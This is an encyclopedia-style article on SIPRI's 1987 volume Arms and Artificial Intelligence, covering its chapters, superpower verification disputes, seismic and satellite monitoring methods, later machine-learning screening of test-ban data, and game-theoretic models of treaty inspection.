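# Arms and Artificial Intelligence (1987): the SIPRI volume on computing for arms control and verification

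## The book, its authors and its view of computing in arms control

*Arms and Artificial Intelligence* is a collection of essays on the possible uses of computers for weapons and for the treaties that limit them. Oxford University Press published it in 1987 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute founded in 1966 and funded mainly by the Swedish parliament. Allan M. Din edited the book and wrote the opening overview. There were thirteen other contributors, and the authors came from six countries. SIPRI presented the book as the first attempt at a broad overview of information technology, particularly machine intelligence, in international security.

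The twelve chapters fall into four parts, and the first is Din's overview. The second explains the technology: Robert Dale introduces artificial intelligence, Lennart E. Fahlén covers hardware, and Alex M. Andrew compares human and machine intelligence in conflict. The third part is about military uses. S. Ingvar Åkersten writes about the Strategic Computing Programme, a Pentagon research effort. Randolph Nikutta writes about the automated battlefield, and Herbert Lin about software for missile defence. Three Soviet authors, Gennady B. Kochetkov, Vladimir P. Averchev and Viktor M. Sergeev, contributed a chapter called "Artificial intelligence and disarmament" to the same part of the book.

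Part IV, "Applications in arms control analysis", covers what computers could do for treaties. Torleiv Orhaug writes about computers in monitoring and verification. Paul K. Davis describes knowledge-based simulation, which combines rule-based models of decision makers with numerical models of forces. Steven J. Brams and Marc Kilgour apply game theory to verification, with the analysis in a separate appendix. Din closes the book with a chapter on ARMCO-1, a program for nuclear arms control. Orhaug's chapter begins on page 165 of Din's 229-page volume, so this part takes up a little over a quarter of the book, and most of the book is about what AI was and what armed forces wanted from it.

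Din, born in 1945, was a senior research fellow at SIPRI who wrote on space weapons before he wrote on computers. His bibliography at PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, lists "Stopping the Arms Race in Outer Space" (1983) and "Nuclear Test Bans" (1987). His essay "Strategic Computing: New Risks and Vulnerabilities" appeared in SIPRI's anniversary volume *Arms and Disarmament* (1986), in the part on the military use of outer space. He also contributed to SIPRI's survey of the world's nuclear weapons for 1986. Din knew the arsenals and the negotiations well, and he tried to build ARMCO-1 as something negotiators could use.

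### Superpower arms control in 1986 and 1987

Arms control means limits on weapons or their use, agreed between states that remain rivals. It is a more modest aim than disarmament. According to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Disarmament*, academic specialists adopted the term "arms control" in the early 1950s because "disarmament" carried utopian expectations, and most of them wanted to improve the system of nuclear deterrence rather than abolish it.

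By 1986 the leaders of both superpowers were talking in utopian terms again. President Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in March 1983, a programme for a missile shield, partly in space, that was supposed to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". General Secretary Gorbachev countered in January 1986 with a timetable for abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. When they met at Reykjavik that October, they came surprisingly close on numbers. Both sides' texts would have halved strategic offensive arms by the end of 1991. By the end of 1996, the Soviet text would have eliminated the remaining strategic offensive arms, while the American text would have eliminated all offensive ballistic missiles.

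The Soviet and American texts differed over SDI. The Soviet text confined tests of space-based defences to the laboratory for ten years, while the American text allowed whatever the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 permitted. Article V of the treaty bans the development, testing and deployment of space-based defences, but in 1985 lawyers and officials in the Reagan administration argued that the ban covers only technology of the kind known in 1972. Under that interpretation, the ban would have barely restricted SDI.

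Christoph Bertram, who reviewed the year's negotiations in SIPRI's *Yearbook 1987*, concluded that the basis for an agreement "simply did not exist". He put SDI first among the causes, but also blamed the rival utopias and a divided US government in which the opponents of arms control usually won. Din, writing with Arkin, Burrows and others in *Nuclear weapons*, had reached a similar judgement the year before. They wrote that success in the talks seemed to depend on an agreement about strategic defences, and that such an agreement looked unlikely.

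The deadlock then partly broke. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped limits on SDI as a condition for a deal on intermediate-range missiles, and in December the two sides signed the INF Treaty, which abolished their ground-launched missiles of that class. SIPRI titled the opening chapter of its next yearbook "1987—the turning-point?".

### Why verification was in dispute

A state that limits its weapons wants to know that its rival is doing the same. Monitoring means collecting and processing data on what a treaty partner is doing, and verification means judging from those data whether the partner is keeping the treaty. In the mid-1980s the superpowers relied mostly on national technical means, which were their own satellites, seismometers and other sensors operating from outside the partner's territory.

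Soviet leaders before Gorbachev had accepted inspectors on Soviet territory only in individual cases, and to a degree. In his January 1986 plan, Gorbachev offered both national means and on-site inspection for every step, along with "any additional means of verification". Soviet diplomats took another six months to adopt his position. Then, in the Stockholm negotiations on military activities in Europe, the Soviet Union agreed for the first time to compulsory inspections of its territory by foreign teams. This matters when weighing the technical proposals in Din's book, because the largest advance in verification in those years came from a political decision in Moscow and owed little to better data processing.

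Disputes over existing treaties still continued. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration repeatedly alleged that Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. Allan Krass, in the same yearbook as Bertram, checked the allegation against the precision of the seismic estimates. American seismologists could estimate the yield of a Soviet test with a standard deviation of about 30 per cent. If the Soviet Union had fired a series of devices at exactly 150 kilotons, one in six would have appeared to exceed 195 kilotons, and one in forty to reach 240 or more. The largest American estimate for any Soviet test since 1974 was 250 kilotons, and Krass considered the record consistent with compliance.

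An accuser who treated every reading above 195 kilotons as proof of cheating would therefore raise a false alarm, a signal of violation when there was none, on a sixth of the honest tests at the limit. The same measurement error can also hide violations, since a real 170-kiloton test would read below 150 about one time in three. Caution about false alarms thus lowers the detection probability, the chance that the monitoring state notices a violation if there is one. Krass's calculation shows that the American evidence was too weak for the charge, but not that every Soviet test stayed under the limit.

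The SALT II Treaty of 1979, which neither side had ratified but both had observed, led to a different kind of argument. It allowed each side one new type of intercontinental missile. The Soviet Union had introduced two, the SS-24 and the SS-25, but maintained that the SS-25 was only a modernised SS-13, an older missile. The treaty permitted modernisation if length, volume, launch-weight and throw-weight (roughly, the load a missile can carry) changed by no more than 5 per cent. The United States never disproved the Soviet account, perhaps, Bertram thought, because its sensors were imperfect and it lacked comparable data on the SS-13. The Soviet Union fired a few old SS-13s in late 1985, possibly to strengthen its case, and American intelligence remained divided.

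A second charge concerned telemetry, the radio data that a missile transmits during a test. SALT II banned encoding these data only where it impeded verification, and did not define precisely what counted as impeding. On 28 November 1986 the United States deliberately exceeded the SALT II limits. Bertram suspected that the accusations were driven more by a desire to free American programmes from restrictions than by a commitment to arms control, in which case better monitoring would not have saved the treaty.

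### What an expert system does

ARMCO-1 was an expert system, a program that draws conclusions by applying if-then rules written down from human experts. Its builder questions specialists about how they reach a judgement and stores their answers as separate rules. A second component, the inference engine, compares the facts of a case with the "if" half of each rule. Where they match, it adds the "then" half to the list of facts and goes through the rules again, so that one conclusion can set off another. A rule for the SS-25 dispute (an invented one, not taken from ARMCO-1) might read:

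> IF the tested missile is more than 5 per cent longer than the declared old model  
> AND the state has already used its allowance of one new type  
> THEN report a possible violation.

The attraction is that an analyst can trace which rules led to an answer and challenge any of them. In principle, two rival governments could even examine the same rules before a dispute arose.

The disputes of 1986 suggest the limits of an expert system. Both governments accepted the 5 per cent limit but disagreed about whether the SS-25 met it, and a person has to supply the measurements to the program. The telemetry clause would have been harder still, because somebody would have had to decide how much encoding was too much before writing a rule, and the negotiators had left that open. An expert system can make reasoning consistent and easy to inspect, which is useful, but it can't correct bad data or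 clarify vague treaty language.

### Help or hindrance

According to Schörnig and Reinhold's *Introduction* (2022), Din warned that the military use of AI could lead to control failures and accidental war, but he also saw that AI could improve arms control.

The first danger was already familiar, because the computers of the North American air defence command had several times wrongly indicated that Soviet missiles were on their way to the United States. Operators had time to find those errors. A defence that must shoot at missiles within minutes of launch gives them much less time and leaves more of the decision to software. Soviet commentators also worried about accidental war from programming errors. In October 1987 the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a US government agency that translated foreign media, circulated an interview on the subject from the Soviet press.

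Lin's chapter, "Software and systems issues in strategic defence", brought SDI into the book. He had been working on the problem since at least February 1985, when he circulated a draft entitled "Military software and BMD: an insoluble problem?" (BMD is ballistic missile defence). Lin's *Software for ballistic missile defense* (1985) replaced that draft. His article *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, published in Scientific American that December, warned that developing reliable software for such a defence "may be impossible". The SIPRI chapter need not repeat these earlier works, but they show that he already doubted whether such software could be made reliable.

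The difficulty lies largely in testing. Engineers make big programs dependable by running them in real use and fixing the failures. Nobody can rehearse a full-scale missile attack by an enemy who keeps his countermeasures secret, so the software would first face real conditions during an actual attack, when it had to work. Several people argued against SDI's computing in those years. Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* collects his own articles, beginning with "The 'Star Wars' Defense Won't Compute" from June 1985. Parnas, a computer scientist, sat on the SDI organisation's panel for identifying the computing problems it would have to solve. He wrote eight short papers on the question and resigned. By May 1988 the matter had reached Congress in the Office of Technology Assessment's report *SDI* (1988), whose full title names both survivability and software.

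Bertram's reading of Soviet motives suggests that Moscow's objection to SDI, the main obstacle at Reykjavik, would have remained even if these critics were right and the shield could never be trusted. He thought that Moscow no longer much feared a working shield, since Soviet studies expressed confidence that accurate strikes on its command and control could blind it. Moscow feared that SDI tests would speed up work on sensors, optics and kinetic-energy weapons, and so move the competition into a field where the Soviet Union was bound to lag. The software argument did not remove that fear, and it had more force in Washington, where it implied that Reagan had refused to trade away something that might never work.

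The Soviet chapter comes directly after Lin's. SIPRI's catalogue lists its title and authors but no abstract, and the title does not show whether Kochetkov, Averchev and Sergeev expected AI to help or to harm. Din placed the chapter under military and strategic implications, separate from the applications in Part IV. Its title also uses "disarmament", the term in Gorbachev's plan, while Din's own chapter titles use "arms control" or "arm control". Little can be inferred from the word, though, because the United Nations used "disarmament" for everything from small confidence-building steps to complete abolition.

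Monitoring systems already depended on computers, so Orhaug, at least, was writing about an established use. But the military and arms control uses of computing that Din contrasted were not equally funded in 1987. Even after Congress cut its request from $4.8 billion, SDI had $3.2 billion for the year, far more than was available for a game-theoretic model or a small expert system.

### Reception

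*Millennium*, a journal of international studies, published a *Book Review* (1989) of the book (vol. 18, pp. 113–115). The book then cost £25. The same year, a review in a journal for builders of expert systems cited it alongside works on "Star Wars" and on AI and society.

Schörnig and Reinhold gave the book much stronger praise in 2022. In the introduction to their own volume, *Armament, Arms Control and Artificial Intelligence*, they called it "seminal" because Din had seen both sides of military AI while it was still a niche technology. To show how far computing had advanced since then, they compared the 275,000 transistors on an Intel processor of 1985 with the more than 3 billion on a current one. The methods had also changed, from expert systems to machine learning, in which a program derives patterns from data instead of being given rules. Even so, they used the subtitle of their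 volume to describe machine learning as "Janus-faced", which is the same idea as Din's double edge. SIPRI had returned to the question in 2020, when Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues devoted a chapter to the positive and negative effects of AI on nuclear risk and on strategic stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons.

Schörnig and Reinhold credit Din with having asked the right question early. That is a smaller claim, and easier to defend, than the usual meaning of "seminal", which is that later work grew out of a book. Their introduction cites only one chapter from Part IV, Orhaug's on monitoring and verification.

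## Processing seismic and satellite data to monitor treaties

Torleiv Orhaug's chapter, "Computer applications in monitoring and verification technologies", takes up fourteen pages of Din's book. SIPRI lists it without an abstract, and the title could cover both seismic records and satellite pictures, so it is uncertain whether he dealt with both. Orhaug specialised in images and published on pattern recognition and image processing in the 1970s, partly through the Swedish defence research institute, FOA. According to Gärdebo (2018), in *Bildens behandling och utvecklingen av digital fjärranalys*, FOA developed Sweden's first digital image analysis system, Piccola, in the early 1970s.

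In SIPRI's *Verification* (1985), Krass wrote that data processing deserved attention because he thought seismic detection and satellite photography already worked close to their theoretical limits, while information processing and artificial intelligence might still be far from theirs. If he was right, a state could learn more about its rival by processing its data better than by buying better sensors.

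### From ground vibration to a suspected test

Underground nuclear tests were the hardest kind to monitor, because only seismic waves reveal them at a distance. An analyst has to find out whether something happened, where, and whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. Frode Ringdal directed NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic observatory that grew out of a 1968 agreement with the United States. In *Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (1987), he described this work to a committee of NATO parliamentarians a few months before the INF Treaty.

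The first step in processing seismic data is to detect the signal. A good seismometer registers movements of about a millionth of a millimetre, so wind, surf and traffic keep its trace moving constantly. A digital filter removes vibrations that are slower or faster than the signals of interest. The detection program then computes the average power of the trace over about the last two seconds and divides it by the average over roughly the last thirty. When the ratio stays above a set threshold for several checks in a row, the program records a detection. A lower threshold catches weaker events, but also more bursts of noise.

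An array of sensors improves the chance of detecting a weak seismic signal. NORESS, which Norway and the United States installed in 1984 and 1985, had 25 sensor sites within a circle three kilometres across. A wave from a given direction reaches each site at a slightly different time. In a technique called beamforming, a computer shifts each trace to correct for the expected delay, then adds the traces together. This strengthens the signal, while the noise, which differs from site to site, partly cancels out.

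If each of N sensors records the same signal, of amplitude s, with independent noise of standard deviation σ, then adding the recordings together gives a signal of amplitude N × s. The variances of independent noise add, so the summed noise has a standard deviation of √N × σ. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves by a factor of √N, which is 5 for 25 sensors. Seismic magnitude is a base-10 logarithmic scale of amplitude, and log 5 is about 0.7, so a 25-sensor array can detect events about 0.7 of a magnitude unit smaller than a single sensor can.

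Ringdal puts the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion in hard rock at about 4.0. The same explosion in dry, loose ground might measure 3.0 to 3.5, so a detection gain of 0.7 offsets much of the reduction a state could achieve by moving a secret test there. That gain would not be enough if the state fired the bomb in a large underground cavity, which could in theory reduce the magnitude to well below 3.0.

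The calculation is an ideal case, since sensors close together may record the same noise. The designers of NORSAR's older, larger array spaced its sensors about three kilometres apart to avoid this at frequencies of 1 to 2 hertz. NORESS could be much denser because its designers tuned it to 2 to 10 hertz. The signal can also differ between sensors. The recorded strength of an apparent Soviet test at Semipalatinsk in 1971 varied by a factor of 20 across the 100 kilometres of the older array. Even so, NORESS detected events well below magnitude 3.0 at distances of up to 1,500 kilometres, which suggests that Krass was somewhat too pessimistic about seismology.

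The same beams help to locate the event. NORSAR's computers formed about 200 of them at once, each aimed at a different region of the world, and took the region of the strongest beam as a first estimate of the source. For nearer events, NORESS used the delay between P-waves, which cross the array at about 8 kilometres per second, and S-waves, which cross it at about 4. If the waves keep those speeds along the whole path, each second of delay corresponds to 8 kilometres of distance, so a delay of one minute puts the source about 480 kilometres away.

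A single array still locates distant events poorly, and NORSAR's median error for them was over 100 kilometres. A network is more accurate, using a computer to search for the position, depth and time that best fit the arrivals at four or more stations. An expert group at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva had proposed a network of about fifty stations and expected it to locate magnitude 5 events to within 10 to 20 kilometres across much of the northern hemisphere.

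Telling an explosion from an earthquake is harder. An explosion pushes outwards equally in all directions, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slip past each other. Earthquakes therefore produce much stronger surface waves relative to the P-wave, so analysts compare the strength of the two. Surface waves are the slow waves that travel along the top of the earth's crust. The method works well for explosions of ten kilotons or more in firm rock, but the surface waves of a very small event may disappear in the noise. It also can't show that an explosion was nuclear, since mines and quarries set off large chemical charges. Inspectors may need to sample for radioactivity at the site to settle that.

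### The first expert systems for test-ban monitoring

Computers in 1987 could detect signals, form beams and make a first estimate of an event's location without human help. The volume of data was manageable, since the line from NORESS carried 64 kilobits per second, or less than 700 megabytes a day. Analysts at NORSAR still reviewed the results and had to reprocess about 30 per cent of the events. Ringdal expected a global network to detect more than ten thousand events a year, and thought the data centres would need better automatic methods to keep up.

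Several teams tried expert systems. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, built one to interpret NORESS data to help monitor a test ban, and presented it at a conference, probably in November 1987. *SEA (Seismic Event Analyzer)* describes a program that followed the problem-solving steps of a human analyst and prepared events for review. The analyst could question the chain of reasoning behind an answer, or take over and interpret the data by hand.

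*Initial results from the Intelligent Monitoring System* (Bratt, Swanger and colleagues, 1990) reported on a larger system that ran for eight weeks in the autumn of 1989, processing data from NORESS and a second Norwegian array, ARCESS. Its rules combined general seismology with knowledge of particular areas. Other programs compared the system's answers with the analysts' corrections and marked the rules that the analysts had overruled, so that the builders could revise them.

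The final list for the eight weeks contained 1,580 events within about 2,000 kilometres of the arrays, more than half of them below magnitude 1. For nearly 60 per cent, the analysts accepted the computer's answer unchanged or moved the location by less than 25 kilometres. That is impressive for 1989, but the figure probably overstates the system's accuracy. It excludes any false events that the analysts deleted. The analysts also started from the computer's answer, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

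The builders had written the system's rules from experience with NORESS, and Bratt and colleagues traced many of its mistakes to differences at ARCESS. The system had most trouble with mines on the Kola Peninsula and in northern Sweden, where several charges close together produced overlapping signals. This matters because mines are an obvious place to hide a small test. A network of fifty stations would have needed a great deal of local knowledge, which somebody would have had to write down and keep up to date.

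### Comparing satellite pictures

Image processing also goes from measurement to judgement in steps. Suppose an analyst has two satellite pictures of a desert, taken a year apart, and wants to know whether anyone has been preparing a test.

A program first corrects the brightness of the pictures, because the height of the sun, haze and the state of the camera all alter it. It then aligns them by matching fixed points such as road junctions and stretching one picture to fit the other. An alignment error of a single pixel will make every road and rooftop look as if it had moved. Next, the program subtracts one picture from the other and marks the pixels where the difference exceeds a threshold. As with the seismic detector, a low threshold finds more real changes and more spurious ones. The program then classifies the changed areas into types such as water, vegetation or bare soil, usually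 by their brightness in several colour bands. The analyst has to decide whether a new patch of bare soil is a quarry, a building site or the top of a test shaft.

In *Earth satellites and air and ground-based activities*, a Stockholm thesis, Ekblad tried the method on test sites. In the case he studied, subtracting one Landsat picture from another easily revealed an underground explosion, although each pixel covered 30 metres of ground. With 10-metre pictures from the French SPOT satellites, he could, under certain conditions, detect preparations for the explosion. He also found that analysts need other information to interpret the images, and that photographing one site every day from low orbit could take dozens of satellites.

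Seismic data can supply some of that other information. A seismic location with an error of 15 kilometres leaves an area of about 700 square kilometres to search, or 7 million pixels at SPOT's resolution, and the analyst can use the time of the event to choose which pictures to compare. Before a test, analysts have no seismic signal to narrow the search, so they have to cover much more ground to find preparations.

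Computers of the 1980s could do every step except the last, though slowly. At a resolution of 10 metres, an image of an area 60 kilometres square contains 36 million pixels, and a comparison needs two such images. Most workstations of 1987 could not hold that much in memory and had to process it in pieces. They could sort pixels by colour, but people had to recognise the drilling rigs and missile transporters. Schörnig (2022), writing for the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, judged that a lack of processing power and affordable memory had severely restricted the AI in Din's book. That fits images well but seismic data less well, since the Norwegian arrays already ran in real time and their expert systems failed mainly because they lacked the right rules.

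### The false alarm problem

Because cheating is rare, even an accurate program can raise mostly false alarms, and faster computers would not have changed that. If a network records 10,000 natural events a year and a program mistakes 1 per cent of them for explosions, it will raise about 100 false alarms. If one state carries out a single secret test that year and the program detects it, one alert in 101 is real. A government that made an accusation after every alert would be wrong 99 per cent of the time.

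To bring the false alarms down to one a year, the error rate would have to fall to 1 in 10,000. A second check can achieve this if it also errs 1 per cent of the time and its errors are independent of the first's. But each check may also dismiss a real test. If each has a detection probability of 90 per cent, only 81 per cent of real tests will pass both. Seismic checks are also seldom independent, since a weak event gives poor surface waves, a poor depth estimate and a poor location. Satellite pictures and inspections are valuable partly because they fail for different reasons than seismic checks do.

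By 1987 NORSAR had recorded about 100,000 earthquakes and little more than 500 presumed nuclear explosions, even though several states were testing regularly. Under a test ban, nearly everything a network detects would be something other than a nuclear explosion.

### From rules to probabilities

Researchers began to move away from hand-written rules quite soon. NORSAR's own researchers developed a numerical method for deciding which signals belong to the same event. In a trial on 77 events, it did at least as well as the corresponding part of the Intelligent Monitoring System.

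Governments began to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Its organisation, the CTBTO, runs a data centre in Vienna much like the one Ringdal had outlined. The centre's newer software, NET-VISA, began as a research idea in 2009 and is now one of the analysts' regular tools. It uses a model of how seismic waves travel and how stations respond, rather than a rule that two signals from the same direction belong together. For any proposed set of events, the model gives the probability of the detections the stations reported, and the program searches for the most probable set of events. CTBTO (2023) pointed out that these automatic lists of events would give the centre's first indication of a suspicious explosion. In *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (2025), Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues added starting probabilities drawn from a long record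 of past data.

The standard automatic lists still contain many mistakes. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 587,407 entries in the centre's first list, from October 2013 to November 2023. Analysts had rejected more than 58 per cent of them. In most of these "false events", the software had joined unrelated signals into an event that never happened, rather than wrongly reporting a nuclear test. The remaining entries come to about 24,000 real events a year, well above the ten thousand that Ringdal had mentioned. A 1 per cent error rate would therefore produce some 240 false alarms a year.

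An experienced analyst spots a false event partly from the stations that recorded nothing. If an earthquake was strong enough for a station in Norway to detect, a closer station with less background noise should have detected it too. To apply this reasoning, Cohen and colleagues scored each entry on how likely each of 45 stations was to have recorded or missed the event if it was real, and on how well the arrival times and amplitudes fitted. They combined the scores using logistic regression, a simple method that weights each score and converts the weighted sum into a probability.

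Each classifier was set to keep 95 per cent of the real events and judged by the share of false ones it rejected. With only basic facts such as depth, magnitude and the number of stations, logistic regression rejected 30 per cent. Adding the fit of times and amplitudes raised this to 35 per cent, and adding the scores for recording and missing stations raised it to 59 per cent. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, rejected 64 per cent using only the pattern of stations, and 72 per cent when it also had the scores, which draw on the experts' knowledge of physics.

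Other researchers rely more on learning from data. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025) uses about 200,000 recordings from the Pacific Northwest to train and compare programs that sort signals into earthquakes, explosions, surface events such as landslides, and noise. The paper's small neural network, a program that adjusts many numerical weights to fit its examples, scans a day of data from a station in nine seconds on ordinary hardware. At only 1.2 megabytes, it would have fitted into the memory of a good workstation in 1987, but the builders of expert systems lacked a huge collection of labelled examples and the computing power to learn from it. The region has no nuclear test site, so its explosions are at best a stand-in for a nuclear test.

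Neural networks now do some of the satellite image analysis that once required a person. Lueck (2019), in *Machine Learning-Powered Artificial Intelligence in Arms Control*, describes how successive layers of a network pick out edges, then contours, then parts of objects. Schörnig mentions a project that trained a program to distinguish uranium mills from harmless copper mills, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material, had been discussing such uses for some years. In 2022 many of these projects were still demonstrations. As in seismic screening, false alarms can outnumber real finds, because the world has many more ordinary mines and mills than secret ones.

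### Would states accept an algorithm's verdict?

Analysts could trace the reasoning of a 1980s expert system. A neural network may have millions of weights, and Lueck notes that even its developers often can't tell how it reached a result. More accurate methods also tend to be harder to explain. A government accused on such evidence could deny the charge, and the accuser would have no reasoning to show anyone. The accused government might also suspect that the accuser had tampered with the software or the training data.

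Schörnig answers that AI should only support human inspectors for the foreseeable future, and that international teams in impartial institutions could write the programs. This meets much of the objection, because if a program flags a suspicious event, seismologists from any country can examine the original recordings and argue from those. In the 1980s, the Geneva experts similarly proposed that the data centres should send out their results without interpreting the evidence on whether an event was an explosion, leaving governments to make that judgement and any accusation.

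The answer works less well for events a program discards, because analysts can recheck an alert but will not see an entry that has disappeared from the list. At the setting Cohen and colleagues used for comparison, a classifier loses 5 per cent of real events. In their final test year, which had 61,658 entries, that would be around 1,300 events if the share of real events was the same as in the whole period. The random forest would have spared analysts about 4,500 more false events than logistic regression, but its decisions are much harder to check. With so many real events at stake, the case for the simpler method is strong, at least until analysts can regularly sample what the program discards.

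A state that wants to cheat can also read a published rule. Cohen and colleagues left the location of an event out of the final classifier, although including it might have improved the results, because a state could have looked for places where the program tends to dismiss what it detects. A rule based on physics is less useful to a cheat, because a government that knows exactly which stations should record its explosion still has to keep the signal from reaching them.

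## Game theory and the deterrence of cheating

A state considering cheating will first ask how likely its rival is to notice, and the rival knows this when it decides how closely to watch. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations, in which each side's best choice depends on what the other is likely to do.

Steven Brams, a professor of politics at New York University, and Marc Kilgour, a mathematician at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, applied game theory to treaties in chapter 11 of Din's book, "Verification and stability: A game-theoretic analysis". SIPRI's catalogue lists the chapter and its appendix without an abstract. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, places the chapter among the models in which all the evidence comes from a single indicator that reads either "guilty" or "innocent" and is sometimes wrong.

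The chapter seems only loosely connected to artificial intelligence, since its model of when to cheat and when to accuse can be solved without AI. The model does fit SIPRI's description of the book as dealing with decision-making, and of its last part as covering "arms control verification and modelling".

### The verification game

Game theorists had worked on inspections since the early 1960s, when talks on a complete nuclear test ban stalled because the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. According to O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, several mathematicians then studied an inspector who faces a series of suspicious events with a fixed quota of inspections, so that each one used leaves fewer to deter later tests. One of them, Michael Maschler, showed that the inspector gains by publicly committing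 to a strategy before examining the evidence.

Brams and Kilgour made public commitment central to their own work. Their book *Game Theory and National Security*, first published in 1988, includes a chapter on verification, and Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, describes the model and builds on it. One state decides whether to comply with a treaty or violate it. The other, the inspector, sees imperfect evidence and either accepts the state's conduct or challenges it. Weissenberger, who worked at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, ranked the four outcomes as follows, and referred readers to Brams and Kilgour for the reasons:

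| Outcome | Inspector's ranking | Inspected state's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| State complies, inspector accepts | Best | Second |
| State complies, inspector challenges | Second | Worst |
| State violates, inspector challenges | Third | Third |
| State violates, inspector accepts | Worst | Best |

The inspected state would most like to cheat unnoticed, but it would rather comply unchallenged than face a challenge. The inspector can use that preference by adopting Brams and Kilgour's "optimal inducement strategy", in which it commits to consulting its detector with a certain probability and otherwise accepting or challenging without consulting it. The inspector chooses the probabilities so that compliance is the inspected state's better option, with no more false accusations than necessary.

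Weissenberger found that a better way to get the same effect is to change how much evidence the inspector requires before challenging. Ignoring the detector at random discards strong evidence as readily as weak, while a stricter standard of proof discards only weak evidence.

### A worked example

An invented example, much simpler than Brams and Kilgour's model, shows how deterrence works. A state gains b if it cheats unnoticed and loses c if the inspector catches it. If it complies, it gains and loses nothing. The inspector inspects with probability q, and an inspection catches a violation with probability d. The overall detection probability is therefore q × d, and the state's expected gain from cheating is

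> (1 − qd) × b − qd × c.

Suppose a state gains b from an undetected violation and loses c if it is caught. If the inspector inspects with probability q and each inspection detects a violation with probability d, the state's expected gain from cheating is (1 − qd)b − qdc. This is zero or less when qd is at least b/(b + c). If b is 1 and c is 4, the threshold is 0.2, so a one-in-five chance of detection is enough to remove the expected gain. An inspector whose inspections catch half of all violations would then have to inspect 40 per cent of the time. If inspections catch fewer than one violation in five, the state can expect to gain from cheating even under constant inspection.

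The inspector also has to convince the state that it will inspect 40 per cent of the time. Suppose that an inspection costs the inspector 1, an undetected violation costs it 20 and a detected violation costs it nothing. If the state were certain to comply, inspections would waste money and the inspector would stop them, which would make cheating worthwhile again. When both sides choose at the same time, the only stable result is for the inspector to inspect 40 per cent of the time and the state to cheat 10 per cent of the time, which costs the inspector 2 on average. If the inspector could commit in advance to inspecting slightly more than 40 per cent of the time, the state would comply and the cost would fall to about 0.4.

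Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, reached the same conclusion in a fuller model. When the two sides moved simultaneously, compliance was not certain in any of the three possible equilibria (outcomes from which neither side would gain by departing alone). An inspector that first announced a strategy and credibly committed to it could deter cheating with certainty, provided its detection probability was high enough. Both sides were generally better off. Brams and Kilgour (2012), in *Inducible Games*, extended the idea to other conflicts, in which one player uses an imperfect detector and responds in kind with specified probabilities. They found that such a commitment could stabilise a good outcome in 20 of the 57 basic two-player games in which the players disagree about which outcome is best.

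The weak point is the credibility of the inspector's threats, because once the other side complies, the inspector is tempted to save money by not inspecting. A treaty can help by fixing a yearly schedule of inspections, but it can't easily bind a government to make accusations. O'Neill objected that in some of these models the inspector has to accuse the other side even when it believes that side is innocent and would rather keep the treaty. A sensible government would not make that accusation unless something forced it to keep its word.

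### Better technology, fewer inspections

Suppose new sensors raise the share of violations an inspection catches from 50 to 80 per cent. The threshold of 0.2 does not change, so the inspector now needs to inspect only 25 per cent of the time. In *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, Wittman (1989) listed several "paradoxes of information", including the result that countries use verification technology less often as it improves. The sensor example is one way to understand that result.

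Fewer inspections do not weaken deterrence here. The detection probability is still one in five, and if the inspector can't commit itself in advance, the rate of cheating falls from 10 per cent to about 6. Negotiators at the test-ban talks could have used this reasoning. For a given number of suspicious events, three visits that each detect 70 per cent of violations deter as well as seven that each detect 30 per cent, although a critic who counted only the visits would think three much weaker.

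The paradox depends on what the inspector wants. An inspector that only wants to deter cheating can stop at the threshold. One that also fears a state that will cheat whatever the risk may reasonably inspect more, because better sensors make each visit more valuable.

### Payoffs, factions and false alarms

The example assumes that the inspector knows exactly what the other side would gain and lose. An inspector that believes c is 4 will choose a detection probability of 0.2. If c is really 3, deterrence requires a probability of 0.25, so the other side can expect to gain by cheating. Weissenberger noticed the same danger in the more general model, where the inspector's ideal standard of proof only just deters cheating and a small error can lead to a large loss. The inspector can leave a margin for error, but this requires more inspections or leads to more false accusations.

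An inspector may know that cheating would have drawbacks for the cheater but be unsure what to infer from them. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash that looked like a nuclear explosion over the ocean near southern Africa. Sceptics argued that nobody would choose such rough water for a test, but a state that wanted to hide a test might choose an unlikely place for that very reason. O'Neill's model supports the sceptics, because in it an extra drawback always makes cheating less likely overall. The rough sea is still only a reason for doubt, since the model does not give the size of the effect.

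Treating each state as a single rational player is a bigger simplification. *National security games* (Brams and Kilgour, 1988) openly discusses it as a problem of the method. Game theory does not require it, and O'Neill cites a model with six players, made up of each superpower's government, electorate and military-industrial complex. The two complexes can't collude directly, but they know how to advance their common interests. The simplification matters for deterrence because a weapons ministry might receive the gain b while the foreign ministry and the taxpayers bear the loss c. A penalty that would deter the state as a whole may then fail to deter the officials who decide.

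Brams and Kilgour's 1988 model allows for false alarms, which the worked example leaves out. Suppose one inspection in ten of an innocent state ends in a false accusation, which carries the same penalty of 4 as a true one. Complying then protects the state less well against being accused, so with the original sensors the inspector has to inspect 48 per cent of the time instead of 40 to deter cheating. If an inspection were as likely to accuse an innocent state as a guilty one, no amount of inspection would deter cheating.

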